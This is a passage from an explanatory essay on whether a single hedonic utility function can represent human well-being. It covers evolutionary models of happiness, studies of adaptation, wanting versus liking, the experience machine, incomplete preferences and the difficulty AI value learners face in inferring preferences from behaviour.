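Animals can also do well without maximising anything exactly. In an experiment that Robson describes, great tits choosing between two food sources with unknown odds came within 5 per cent of the best possible payoff, although the exact best strategy for such problems is often extremely complicated. Vromen (2003) objects in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson ignores relevant ideas from other evolutionary theories, and that these ideas lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

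### Happiness as a bonus scheme

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) compares happiness to performance pay. An employer who can't see how hard a fruit picker works can still pay her according to how much she picks. Similarly, genes can make a good harvest feel good even though they can't specify which tree to climb.

In an earlier version of the paper, Rayo and Becker (2005) describe a forager whose harvest, y, depends partly on what she does and partly on luck. A body can produce only so much emotion, so her happiness, H(y), has a lowest and a highest possible level, which we can call 0 and 1. She compares actions by the happiness she expects from them, but can't tell two apart if the difference is too small. Rayo and Becker ask which function H would lead her to make the fewest bad choices.

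Suppose one tree yields 10 pieces of fruit on average and another yields 8. Each tree's harvest varies randomly around its average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The forager can't detect a difference in expected happiness smaller than 0.05.

| How happiness depends on the harvest | Better tree | Worse tree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 pieces | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
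| Jumps from 0 to 1 at 50 pieces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Jumps from 0 to 1 at 9 pieces | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Only the jump at 9 lets her tell the trees apart. To see why it is the best possible signal, let f(y | better) and f(y | worse) be the probability densities of a harvest y from each tree. The difference in expected happiness is:

∫ H(y) [f(y | better) − f(y | worse)] dy

This is largest when H is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. A harvest above 9 is more likely to have come from the better tree, and a harvest below 9 from the worse one, so H should jump from 0 to 1 at 9. If the forager can choose among many slightly different actions and is good at telling them apart, the jump should be close to the average harvest from the best action.

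Suppose a rich season raises the averages to 50 and 48. With the jump still at 9, both trees give her a happiness of almost exactly 1, so she can't choose between them. If the jump moves to 49, the figures return to 0.69 and 0.31. She chooses well again, but she is no happier than before, even though she has about five times as much fruit.

The all-or-nothing shape comes from assuming that strong feelings put no burden on the body until they reach a fixed limit. If the burden instead rises quickly enough as feelings move away from a neutral level, the best function is a smooth S-shaped curve, like the value function in prospect theory.

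### Where should the benchmark be?

The best benchmark uses everything that helps to predict the harvest. If good and bad conditions tend to persist, yesterday's harvest is useful. If neighbours share the same weather, their harvests are useful too, because they help to separate the forager's own performance from the weather. When her own conditions drift at random from day to day and her group also shares common shocks, Rayo and Becker derive this benchmark:

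her harvest yesterday + her neighbours' average today − their average yesterday

Suppose she picked 10 yesterday while her neighbours averaged 12. Today they average 15, so her benchmark is 13. If she picks 12, she is disappointed despite doing better than yesterday. If her neighbours average 15 again tomorrow, her benchmark falls to 12, because she has got used to their success as well as her own. Once she always chooses the best action, her happiness depends only on luck.

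Robson reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that a creature can tell only whether an option is above or below a single threshold. If both options fall on the same side, it has to guess. It makes the fewest mistakes if the threshold is at the median of the options it encounters, and then it chooses wrongly a quarter of the time. With nine thresholds, it does best if they divide the options into ten equally common groups, which reduces mistakes to 5 per cent. As the number of thresholds grows, an option's utility approaches its percentile rank. The difference in utility between two meals then depends on how often the creature encounters meals of intermediate quality, so it doesn't measure how much better one meal is than the other, and V can't be calculated without that information.

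Robson and Robalino simulated a creature whose thresholds move towards the options it has recently encountered. When those options improved permanently, its average utility rose sharply, then returned to its old level. If options keep improving, the thresholds lag behind, which keeps average utility above that level.

Some animal experiments are consistent with this. In 1949 David Zeaman trained rats to run for a small reward and then switched them to a large one. They ran faster than rats that had always received the large reward, and rats switched the other way ran more slowly than rats that had always received the small one. Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz later recorded neurons in the frontal lobes of monkeys offered pairs of rewards. Many of the neurons responded more strongly to the signal for a reward when that reward was the better of the two than when it was the worse.

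### Choosing by one function and feeling another

In 1998 David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan expected people in Los Angeles to be more satisfied with their lives, although students in the two places reported similar satisfaction. Someone who moves to California for the sunshine may therefore be disappointed. *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2010) argues that natural selection could produce this kind of error without leading people to choices that harm their reproductive success.

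In their model, a woman makes a choice x₁, such as where to live, sees how it turns out, and then makes a choice x₂, such as how to spend her time there. Her total reproductive success is z = z₁ + z₂, where:

z₁ = f₁(x₁) + s₁

z₂ = γz₁ + f₂(x₁, x₂) + s₂

The functions f₁ and f₂ give the average effects of her choices, s₁ and s₂ are luck, and γ is the share of her early success that carries over. As in Rayo and Becker's model, utility has limits and she can't detect very small differences in it. Let f₁* and f₂* be the average effects when she makes the best choices. As the differences she can't detect shrink towards zero, the best utility functions become:

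U₁ = 1 if z is above (1 + γ)f₁* + f₂*, and 0 if it is below

U₂ = 1 if z is above (1 + γ)z₁ + f₂*, and 0 if it is below

U₁ guides the move, so it is her decision utility at that point. U₂ guides her later choices and is also what she experiences. It uses the result she got, z₁, where U₁ uses the result she could expect from the move, f₁*.

Suppose f₁* is 10, f₂* is 5 and γ is ½. When she is deciding whether to move, a total above 20 seems enough to make her happy. The move goes well and z₁ is 14, which raises her benchmark from 20 to 26. If she then chooses well but has slightly bad luck, with s₂ at −1, her total is 25 and she feels 0. If the move had gone badly, with z₁ at 6, her benchmark would have fallen to 14. Slightly good luck, with s₂ at 1, would then have brought her total to 15 and made her happy.

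Suppose the most she can add in the second period doesn't depend on where she lives. If she chooses well once she is there, U₂ is 1 whenever s₂ is positive, so the expected value of U₂ is ½ wherever she moves. A woman who foresaw the change in her feelings would therefore have no reason to prefer the better place, so natural selection favours women who don't foresee it.

Robson and Robalino conclude that the difference between decision and experienced utility is not a mistake, since each is the best guide to the choices it governs, where "best" means best for leaving descendants. A woman who wants pleasure has still been misled about how much the move will bring. The model also assumes that her benchmark adjusts fully before her next important choice. If the adjustment took ten years, the move could bring her ten years of extra pleasure, and V would include all of it.

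### Do people get used to good and bad fortune?

In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 major lottery winners, 22 people who had not won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Each person rated their happiness and their enjoyment of everyday activities, such as eating breakfast or talking to a friend, from 0 to 5.

| Average rating | Lottery winners | Comparison group | Accident victims |
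|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness now | 4.00 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| Happiness before the event, or six months ago for the comparison group | 3.77 | 3.32 | 4.41 |
| Expected happiness in a couple of years | 4.20 | 4.14 | 4.32 |
| Pleasure in everyday activities | 3.33 | 3.82 | 3.48 |

The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, and they took less pleasure in everyday activities. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group, although people often cite the study as evidence that we adapt to anything. The study relied on people's memories of how happy they had been before the events, and groups of 22 are too small to rule out a moderate gain from winning.

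Larger studies have found gains. In *Money and Mental Wellbeing* (2007), Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald followed British people who won between £1,000 and £120,000. Two years later, their mental health had improved compared with that of people who had won little or nothing. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had not won large prizes, and the difference did not seem to fade. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller.

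That difference matters for the hedonic model because h is supposed to measure feelings. Money may leave people more satisfied with their lives without making their days much more pleasant. Adaptation to misfortune is also limited. Richard Lucas (2007) used surveys that followed people in Germany and Britain before and after they became disabled, and found that their life satisfaction fell and mostly stayed lower. So the evidence better supports a benchmark that adjusts partially, at a speed that depends on the event, than one that always adjusts fully.

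Comparison with other people may help explain the Easterlin paradox. Richer people within a country usually report more satisfaction than poorer people, but there is less evidence that satisfaction rises as the whole country grows richer. *Happiness, Habits and High Rank* (Clark, 2007) suggests that habituation and comparison also affect other parts of economic and social life. If so, pursuing something other than money might not avoid the problem.

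### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that the brain processes that make an animal pursue a reward, which he calls "wanting", are partly separate from those that make the reward pleasant, which he calls "liking". Experimenters can study liking in rats by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

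Berridge and Terry Robinson used this method to study dopamine, a chemical that some scientists had considered the brain's source of pleasure. In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), they reported that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain would not feed themselves but still reacted normally to sugar. Susana Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice with unusually high levels of dopamine. These mice pursued a sweet reward more eagerly than ordinary mice did, but their faces showed no more liking for it.

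In an experiment published in 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge also separated wanting from remembered pleasure. Rats learned that when a metal lever appeared, they would get an unpleasantly salty squirt in the mouth, and they shrank away from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats eagerly approached and nibbled it, although they had never tasted the salt as pleasant. If their wanting had depended on remembered pleasure, they would have kept avoiding the lever.

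Andrew Evans and colleagues (2006) found related evidence in people with Parkinson's disease, some of whom took their dopamine medication compulsively. The more dopamine a dose released in one part of the brain, the more these patients wanted the drug, but they didn't report liking it more. Wanting and liking may be less separate for other pleasures. In *Dopamine Modulates the Reward Experiences Elicited by Music* (2019), Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 people, on different days, a drug that raises dopamine levels, a drug that blocks dopamine's effects, and a placebo. They enjoyed music more with the first drug and less with the second.

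Robson and Robalino associate pleasure more closely with the brain's opioids than with dopamine, whose exact role they describe as controversial because Schultz and others connect it mainly with learning. But one study they cite found that opioids increased after both tasty and unappetising meals, so opioid levels would be an unreliable measure of pleasure.

If wanting and liking can differ, watching what people approach is a poor way to discover h. An observer might record how strongly someone pursues cigarettes, gambling or sweets and fit a function that predicts her behaviour well but greatly overestimates how much she enjoys them. The students who ignored the duration of pain relied on a faulty memory of their feelings when they chose, but Robinson and Berridge's rats pursued something they had only ever disliked.

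### Do feelings adapt, or only ratings?

A feeling can guide choices well without measuring how good a life is. Suppose two sisters have equally good luck relative to what each has come to expect, but one has far better health, food and friendships. In Rayo and Becker's model, they will be equally happy if their benchmarks have adjusted fully. V will then give their years equal value. This may accurately measure their pleasure, but it fully measures how good their lives are only if nothing except pleasure matters. The feeling may also be suited to conditions that no longer exist. Rayo and Becker apply their argument to ancestral hunter-gatherers and note that modern conditions have changed much faster than people could evolve. For example, a strong liking for sugar is useful when sugar is scarce but can make people ill when it is cheap.

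A defender of the hedonic model can reply that people's ratings may adapt even when their feelings don't. Kahneman called this a satisfaction treadmill, as opposed to a hedonic one. Suppose a man rates his pleasure as a share of the greatest pleasure he can imagine, on a scale from 0 to 5. Before he wins the lottery, his usual pleasure is 8 and the greatest he can imagine is 10, so he gives a rating of 4. Afterwards his usual pleasure rises by half, to 12, but the greatest he can imagine rises to 15, so he still gives a rating of 4.

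Asking people how they feel at the time helps, because they don't have to judge their whole lives against their ambitions. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) repeatedly asked 49 kidney patients, who spent hours at a time connected to a dialysis machine, and 49 healthy people about their moods over a week. The patients reported moods nearly as good as the healthy group's, whereas healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much worse. This makes it less likely that adaptation consists only of lower ambitions. But a patient who has become used to feeling ill might still describe as "pleasant" an hour that he would once have called mediocre.

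A change in how a rating scale is used can't explain the responses of the monkeys' neurons, so those responses are evidence of a signal that really is relative. But the signal may reflect how much a monkey wants a reward rather than how much it enjoys it. In that case, the monkey's pleasure could stay the same while the benchmark it uses to make choices changes.

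## Does a hedonic function capture what people value?

Even a perfect record of how people feel might leave out things they care about. The hedonic model treats pleasures as differing only in amount and gives no weight to anything but pleasure. Philosophers have challenged both assumptions, and some of their objections also apply to any single utility function, whether or not it measures pleasure.

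### Are some pleasures higher than others?

John Stuart Mill agreed with Bentham that only pleasure is worth having for its own sake, but thought its quality matters as well as its quantity. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), excerpted in MIT Open Learning Library's *Reading for Lecture 2*, he proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both which they prefer, leaving aside any sense of duty. If they would not give up one for any amount of the other they could enjoy, the first is higher in quality. Mill thought such people clearly prefer a life that uses their intellect, even if it leaves them less contented.

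If there is no limit to the amount of the lower pleasure, V can't represent this preference. Suppose an hour with a great poem is worth 100 and an hour in a warm bath is worth 1. Then 101 hours in the bath are worth more than the hour with the poem, and raising the poem's value to a million only increases the number of hours in the bath needed to exceed it. We could instead give each life two scores, one for higher and one for lower pleasures, and use the second only to break ties. Sobel (2002), in *Varieties of Hedonism*, finds this view in some of Mill's passages. But a one-in-a-million chance of an extra hour with a poem would then be worth more than a lifetime of baths.

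Mill's wording also allows a milder reading, because he considered only as much of the lower pleasure as a person can enjoy. If baths lose their appeal after 50 hours, they can never bring more than 50 in total, and a poem worth 100 is better than any number of them. V can represent that preference without treating the two pleasures as different in kind.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson noticed that Mill's test can give contradictory results. She would not give up reading fiction for any amount of chocolate, or chocolate for any amount of fiction, so each pleasure would be higher than the other. V can accommodate both preferences if she eventually tires of each pleasure.

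A more basic objection is that pleasures may have no common quality to measure. Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, cites Fred Feldman's comparison of the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cool, invigorating pleasure of a cold beer. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for a feeling that all pleasures share, and found only that people regard them as desirable.

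Some philosophers define a pleasure as an experience that a person wants to continue. This gives all pleasures something in common, but it makes "I want pancakes because they are pleasant" mean little more than "I want pancakes because I want them". It would also make the hedonic function h measure wanting, which can differ from liking.

On Moen's reading, Bentham thought that each pleasant experience produces a separate feeling of pleasure, which varies only in amount. William Alston objected that this feeling would then distract a pianist more as her enjoyment grew, whereas enjoyment usually helps people concentrate. Moen instead compares pleasantness to loudness, an analogy he takes from Shelly Kagan. A violin and a drum sound different, but one can be louder than the other, and their loudness is not a separate sound.

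This is a good answer to the objection that pleasures feel different, but h also has to assign a single number to each whole moment. Moen points out that someone who eats chocolate while pinching her finger can feel pleasure and pain at once, and each feeling may have its own degree of pleasantness. Mill could also accept that the poem and the bath share a scale of pleasantness, and still hold that the poem is worth more than its position on that scale indicates.

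### The experience machine

Robert Nozick asked whether people care about anything besides how their lives feel. In the 1989 version of his thought experiment, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a machine can give you any experiences you want, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You choose whether to connect for life. You won't remember connecting, and everyone else has the same option, so nobody needs you to stay behind.

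Someone who wanted only to maximise V would connect to Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave 79 students Nozick's original 1974 scenario, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. Many philosophers have concluded that contact with reality is good for a person in itself, because that seems to best explain why so many people want it.

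However, people may refuse for other reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who chose reality rejected some part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities, although Nozick had told readers to assume that nobody would need them to stay in reality. The students may also have had a status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are.

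To test for this bias, Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario in 2010. He asked American students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine, and to decide whether to leave. In the version that commentators cite most often, he told students that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, and 3 of 24 (13 per cent) chose reality. The prison gave them a good reason to stay that had nothing to do with the status quo. When he told students nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent stayed, and when he said only that their real lives were nothing like the ones they knew, 59 per cent stayed. These two versions test the bias better, and both percentages are still far above the 16 per cent who chose the machine in Weijers's survey, though the two researchers questioned different groups.

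Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, where he had most of his enjoyable experiences. Fifty-five per cent of students thought that the stranger should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that this scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being. In his earlier survey, which used similar scenarios, 60 per cent chose the machine when the stranger had already spent half his life in one, and 48 per cent when he had not.

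Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel better without changing what they perceive. The share who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Pills are more familiar than the machine, which may explain part of the rise, but the result also suggests that people mind being cut off from the world more than they mind unearned pleasure.

Status quo bias weakens the argument that reality is good for people, but it doesn't show that they maximise V. A student who believes the machine would make her life more pleasant, but refuses it because she dislikes change, is still choosing less pleasure. Someone who stays in the machine need not be a hedonist either. Basil Smith has suggested that such people want to keep their existing relationships, and *Experience machine experiments* examines this possibility with a further survey. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality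 Doesn't Matter*, points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But these people know that the world is virtual, and many of the people they meet there are real.

Roger Crisp and Eden Lin compare two lives that feel exactly the same, which avoids the question of whether to connect to a machine. In one, a woman writes a great novel and her friends love her. In the other, a machine gives her the same experiences. Since h is the same at every moment, V is the same for both lives. Yet most people seem to think the real life is better. We could make h depend on whether the novel exists, but h would then no longer measure how her life feels.

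The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the real novel benefits other people, so we may be judging which life is morally better instead of which is better for her. Both lives are also equally pleasant in the comparison, so anyone who thinks that reality might matter even slightly has a reason to choose the real one. To find out how much reality matters, we would have to ask how much pleasure people would give up for it.

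### Choosing less happiness

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked about more ordinary choices. Their 2,699 respondents were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only 6. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier. Others answered only one of the two questions, so that the researchers could check whether asking both affected the answers.

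Across 13 such scenarios, people chose the option that they expected to make them happier 83 per cent of the time. If the other choices were just careless answers, we would expect about as many in each direction. The Cornell students' answers to some of the questions show a different pattern:

| First option or second option | Chose the option they expected to be happier with | Expected to be happier with the first, chose the second | Expected to be happier with the second, chose the first |
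|---|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Thanksgiving with family or saving the airfare | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| A selective college or a more sociable one | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

These figures leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way. Among the rest, more than a third said they would take the practical career even though they expected to be happier following their passion.

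The students also predicted how each option would affect 11 other aspects of their lives. Among those who expected the same effect on their own happiness, sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status best explained the remaining differences in choice. But their own expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor.

Benjamin and colleagues chose some of the scenarios because they expected considerations other than happiness to matter, so the 83 per cent is not an estimate for decisions in general. However, agreement was lowest for scenarios based on decisions that students had listed as important in their own lives. The researchers also asked about happiness as surveys measure it rather than total momentary pleasure. Expected life satisfaction predicted choices better than expected happiness did, so asking about pleasure instead probably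 wouldn't make the answers fully match people's choices.

Christopher Hsee and colleagues offer an explanation more favourable to hedonism. They argue that people making a choice mistakenly give too little weight to feelings and too much to things they can count, such as salary. This fits the finding that people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. The explanation is less convincing when someone gives up some of her own happiness for her family's, because she may have correctly predicted the loss and thought it worthwhile. The choices were also hypothetical, so people may have described themselves as more dutiful or ambitious than they are.

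### Commitments and unwanted desires

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished two reasons to help other people. If the thought of someone being tortured makes you feel ill, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy. If the thought doesn't make you feel worse, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. V covers sympathy, because another person's suffering lowers your h, but not commitment, because you may give up pleasure to help and get none back.

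A hedonist may suspect that the committed person helps only to avoid guilt. We can test this by imagining a drug that would remove both the guilt and her memory of having done nothing. If avoiding guilt were her only reason to help, she should consider the drug as good as helping, or better if helping is unpleasant. Many people would probably refuse it, but this is a guess about an imaginary drug, open to the same doubts as the answers about Nozick's machine.

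An ordinal utility function can represent commitment more easily than it can represent a man's wish not to have the preferences he acts on. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wishes he didn't. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy to have it. If both men take the drug at every opportunity, the same function represents their choices.

We can distinguish the willing addict from the unwilling one by including the craving in the outcomes. The unwilling addict might rank being free of the craving first, taking the drug second, and craving it without taking it last, with values of 3, 2 and 1. The willing addict would rank taking the drug first. If someone offers both men a cure, only the unwilling addict will accept it. So a single function can represent preferences about preferences if we include them in the outcomes and observe the right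 choices.

But the numbers still don't determine which of the unwilling addict's desires we should help him satisfy. The 2 for taking the drug might mean that he judges it better than enduring the craving, or that he judges it worse and can't stop himself. An observer who records only his choices can't tell a judgement from a failure of self-control. In Benjamin and colleagues' surveys, many respondents also had to say which option they would want themselves to choose. Such questions can help separate judgements from failures of self-control, as long as people answer honestly.

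### Options that no single number can rank

Suppose a woman has job offers from a hospital and an orchestra, and after careful thought she prefers neither to the other. The hospital then offers her slightly better job security. She prefers the new hospital offer to the old one, but she still doesn't prefer it to the orchestra's.

Call the old hospital offer H, the new one H⁺ and the orchestra O. Suppose a function u gives one option a higher number than another exactly when she prefers it. She prefers neither H nor O, so:

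u(H) = u(O)

She prefers H⁺ to H, so:

u(H⁺) > u(H) = u(O)

She must therefore prefer H⁺ to O, but she doesn't. No choice of numbers can avoid this, because two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. If H and O were equally good, even a tiny improvement to one would settle the choice, just as a penny's difference in price would settle a choice between two identical coats.

One explanation is that she prefers one of the jobs but hasn't worked out which. A small improvement to one job won't settle the choice if she is very unsure how much she would enjoy each. Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) gives an example in which this explanation is harder to believe. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the original tea, but not better than the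 coffee. She has tasted both drinks and is judging only how they taste to her, so it isn't clear what information she lacks. If Chang is right, even two simple pleasures may not be measurable on a single scale.

Chang describes the coffee and the tea as "on a par", which she takes to be a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal. Broome instead thinks that "better than" is vague in such cases, much as it can be vague whether a man is bald. On either view, giving each drink one exact number misrepresents the comparison.

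A set of functions can represent the woman's preferences. Suppose she scores each job for security and creativity. One function counts security double, and the other counts creativity double:

| Offer | Security | Creativity | Total with security doubled | Total with creativity doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 8 | 3 | 19 | 14 |
| Hospital, improved | 9 | 3 | 21 | 15 |
| Orchestra | 3 | 8 | 14 | 19 |

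If she prefers one job to another exactly when it has a higher total on both functions, she prefers the improved hospital offer to the original one but has no preference between either of them and the orchestra. The method also works for gambles. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, 2004) proves that if someone's preferences satisfy the other axioms, including a suitable form of continuity, a set of utility functions can represent them. She likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set.

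We could use a set of hedonic functions in the same way. The afternoon that mixed pleasure and pain had a total of 2 or −4, depending on how we weigh a unit of pleasure against a unit of pain. If both weightings are reasonable, we can keep both functions and conclude that the afternoon is neither better nor worse than no experience at all.

However, the set often doesn't determine which option she should choose, and it can allow a bad series of choices. Suppose the woman has accepted the improved hospital offer. She has no preference between the orchestra and either hospital offer, so she might swap the improved offer for the orchestra, and then the orchestra for the original hospital offer. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with a job she considers worse than the one she started with. She can prevent this by refusing any option she ranks below one she has already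 given up, but her choice would then depend on her past offers as well as her current ones.

### Teaching machines what people value

AI researchers who want to build systems that learn what people value and act on it have had to consider the same objections. Sotala (2010) argued in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* that utility functions suit the design of AI systems better than they suit people, whose preferences change and who often hesitate. He described an alternative from psychology, decision field theory, in which a person's attention moves back and forth between possible outcomes until one option has built up enough support. Suppose option A gains 200 if it rains and loses 200 if it is dry, while option B loses 500 if it rains and gains 500 if it is dry. Thinking about rain favours A and thinking about dry weather favours B, so a person may choose differently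 on different days without any change in what she values.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) objects that economists treat preferences as units with no inner structure. A machine meant to serve people's values may also need to know the reasons for their preferences. One of the paper's examples is Frankfurt's addict. In another, children receive the sweets on whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five sweets and get the tray with two, although they understand the rule. A machine that inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer sweets.

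The reasons behind a preference also matter when circumstances change. American law once gave landowners control of all the air above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld that decision. In Sotala's interpretation, the change did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. A record containing only the statement "landowners prefer to control the air above them" would not have shown which part of that control they cared about.

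Sotala suggested, as a preliminary conjecture, defining human values as concepts that the brain has linked with past rewards and that therefore feel good or bad. He focused on what people like, because wanting something without liking it seemed closer to a compulsion than to a value. In this theory, pleasure is part of how values form, but it is not the only thing people value.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise methods that explain a person's behaviour as an attempt to maximise a sum of rewards:

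U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here s is the situation at each step, a is what the person does, and R is a single number. If R measured pleasure, this would be the total inside V, with steps in place of continuous time. One problem is that the value of an act can depend on the past. Giving Ann £10 might fulfil a promise or just be a present, and R gives both the same value unless s includes the promise. The designer therefore has to know in advance which parts of the past matter.

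A utility function for whole sequences of events avoids this problem but is much harder to infer from behaviour. If a man buys ten apples and then two oranges, he may prefer apples. But his purchases equally fit a function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other, and that function would be useless for predicting what he will buy next.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that neither kind of function can represent incomplete preferences. They imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where he may fall into poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They suggest keeping several scores instead of one, so that a system can recognise a hard choice. In their model, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs those standards against one another where possible, and then decides. The weighing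 may leave some options unranked.

### Is one function close enough?

Some readers of Sotala's 2010 essay replied that a model can be useful without being accurate. One pointed out that economists who assume fairly simple preferences can predict that people will buy less of something when its price rises. Sotala agreed that utility functions are sometimes a useful simplification. But the price example supports utility functions in general, not a function that measures pleasure.

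A reader discussing a later essay, *Against utility functions*, went further and argued that any consistent preferences that respect probability must have the structure of a utility function. That is true only if consistency includes completeness. The woman with two job offers doesn't contradict herself by having no preference between them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a more practical reason to use utility functions. A compact function, even an approximate one, is easier to use than a list of every comparison, as with the creature choosing among 100 meals.

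A hedonic function approximates people's preferences better for some choices than for others. A function that predicted students' decisions from their expected happiness alone would be right about 95 per cent of the time for apples and oranges, but only 62 per cent for careers. Testing it only on fruit would not reveal how badly it predicts career choices.

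## Can the function be extended to choices nobody has yet faced?

Researchers can correct a function that fails for careers by asking people about careers, but they can't do the same for thousand-year lives, because nobody has lived that long. Two functions that agree on almost every choice people have made can still imply opposite choices in a situation nobody has faced.

### Two functions that fit the same choices

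Suppose people have only ever had up to 3 units of some good thing, and let x be the amount a woman has. Two candidates for its value to her, with ln for the natural logarithm, are:

f(x) = 10(1 − e^(−x/10))

g(x) = 10 ln(1 + x/10)

| Amount, x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| 20 | 8.65 | 10.99 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 46.15 |

The two values differ by about 1 per cent at 3 units and by less below that. An observer could try to separate the functions by asking her what chance of 3 units, with nothing otherwise, would be as good as 1 unit for certain. She should answer 36.7 per cent if f is right and 36.3 per cent if g is right, but few people know their preferences that precisely.

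Suppose she can now choose between 20 units for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. Under f, the 20 units are worth 8.65 and the gamble 5, so she should take the 20. Under g, the 20 units are worth 10.99 and the gamble about 23, so she should gamble. The function f never exceeds 10, so no prize could make an even chance worth more than 5, while g has no upper limit.

More precise measurements would eventually distinguish f from g, but they wouldn't distinguish f from a function that equals it up to 3 units and then falls, as the pleasure of eating does once a person is full. To rule out such a function, the observer needs an explanation of what limits pleasure, which ratings of ordinary days don't provide.

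### Three explanations of the same behaviour

The functions f and g predict different choices, so a bold enough experiment could distinguish them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse problem, which remains even if an observer can predict everything a person will do. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research that tries to infer what people want from how they act.

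Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, R, which scores what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her mistakes and biases. If π is her behaviour, an explanation fits whenever:

p(R) = π

Suppose a woman always chooses tea over a walk. At least three explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would serve her |
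|---|---|---|
| Tea (R) | She takes what she wants most | Tea |
| The walk (−R) | She takes what she wants least | The walk |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed habit | It makes no difference |

Each explanation predicts that she will have tea, so watching her for longer can't show which is right. If we can choose the planner freely, any reward function fits her behaviour, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. This makes it risky for a machine to act on her behalf, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour will make its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

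Nobody seriously thinks that she longs for a walk and fails to take one every time. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out such explanations by choosing the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes R and p. Suppose a sensible description of the woman, including all her values and biases, takes a million characters. Running that program produces her behaviour, so a few extra lines can define a habit that copies the behaviour with no goal behind it. The habit explanation therefore can't be much longer than the sensible one. To get the explanation with −R, we put a minus sign in front of every value and make the planner reverse its choices, which adds almost nothing to the program's length.

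They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the habit explanation, because it contains information about which of her acts are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers influenced how much the participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the biases would have to give the size of every such effect. This part of the argument is less secure than the rest. The comparison of lengths also depends on the computer language, since someone could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character.

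The result means that our knowledge of what the woman wants comes partly from assumptions that her behaviour doesn't supply. Measuring her feelings separately, as Kahneman did with a knob and a row of lights, helps only if we assume that she turns the knob up when she feels worse. That is a very reasonable assumption, but turning a knob is also behaviour, and we could explain it in the same three ways.

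### Adding assumptions about mistakes

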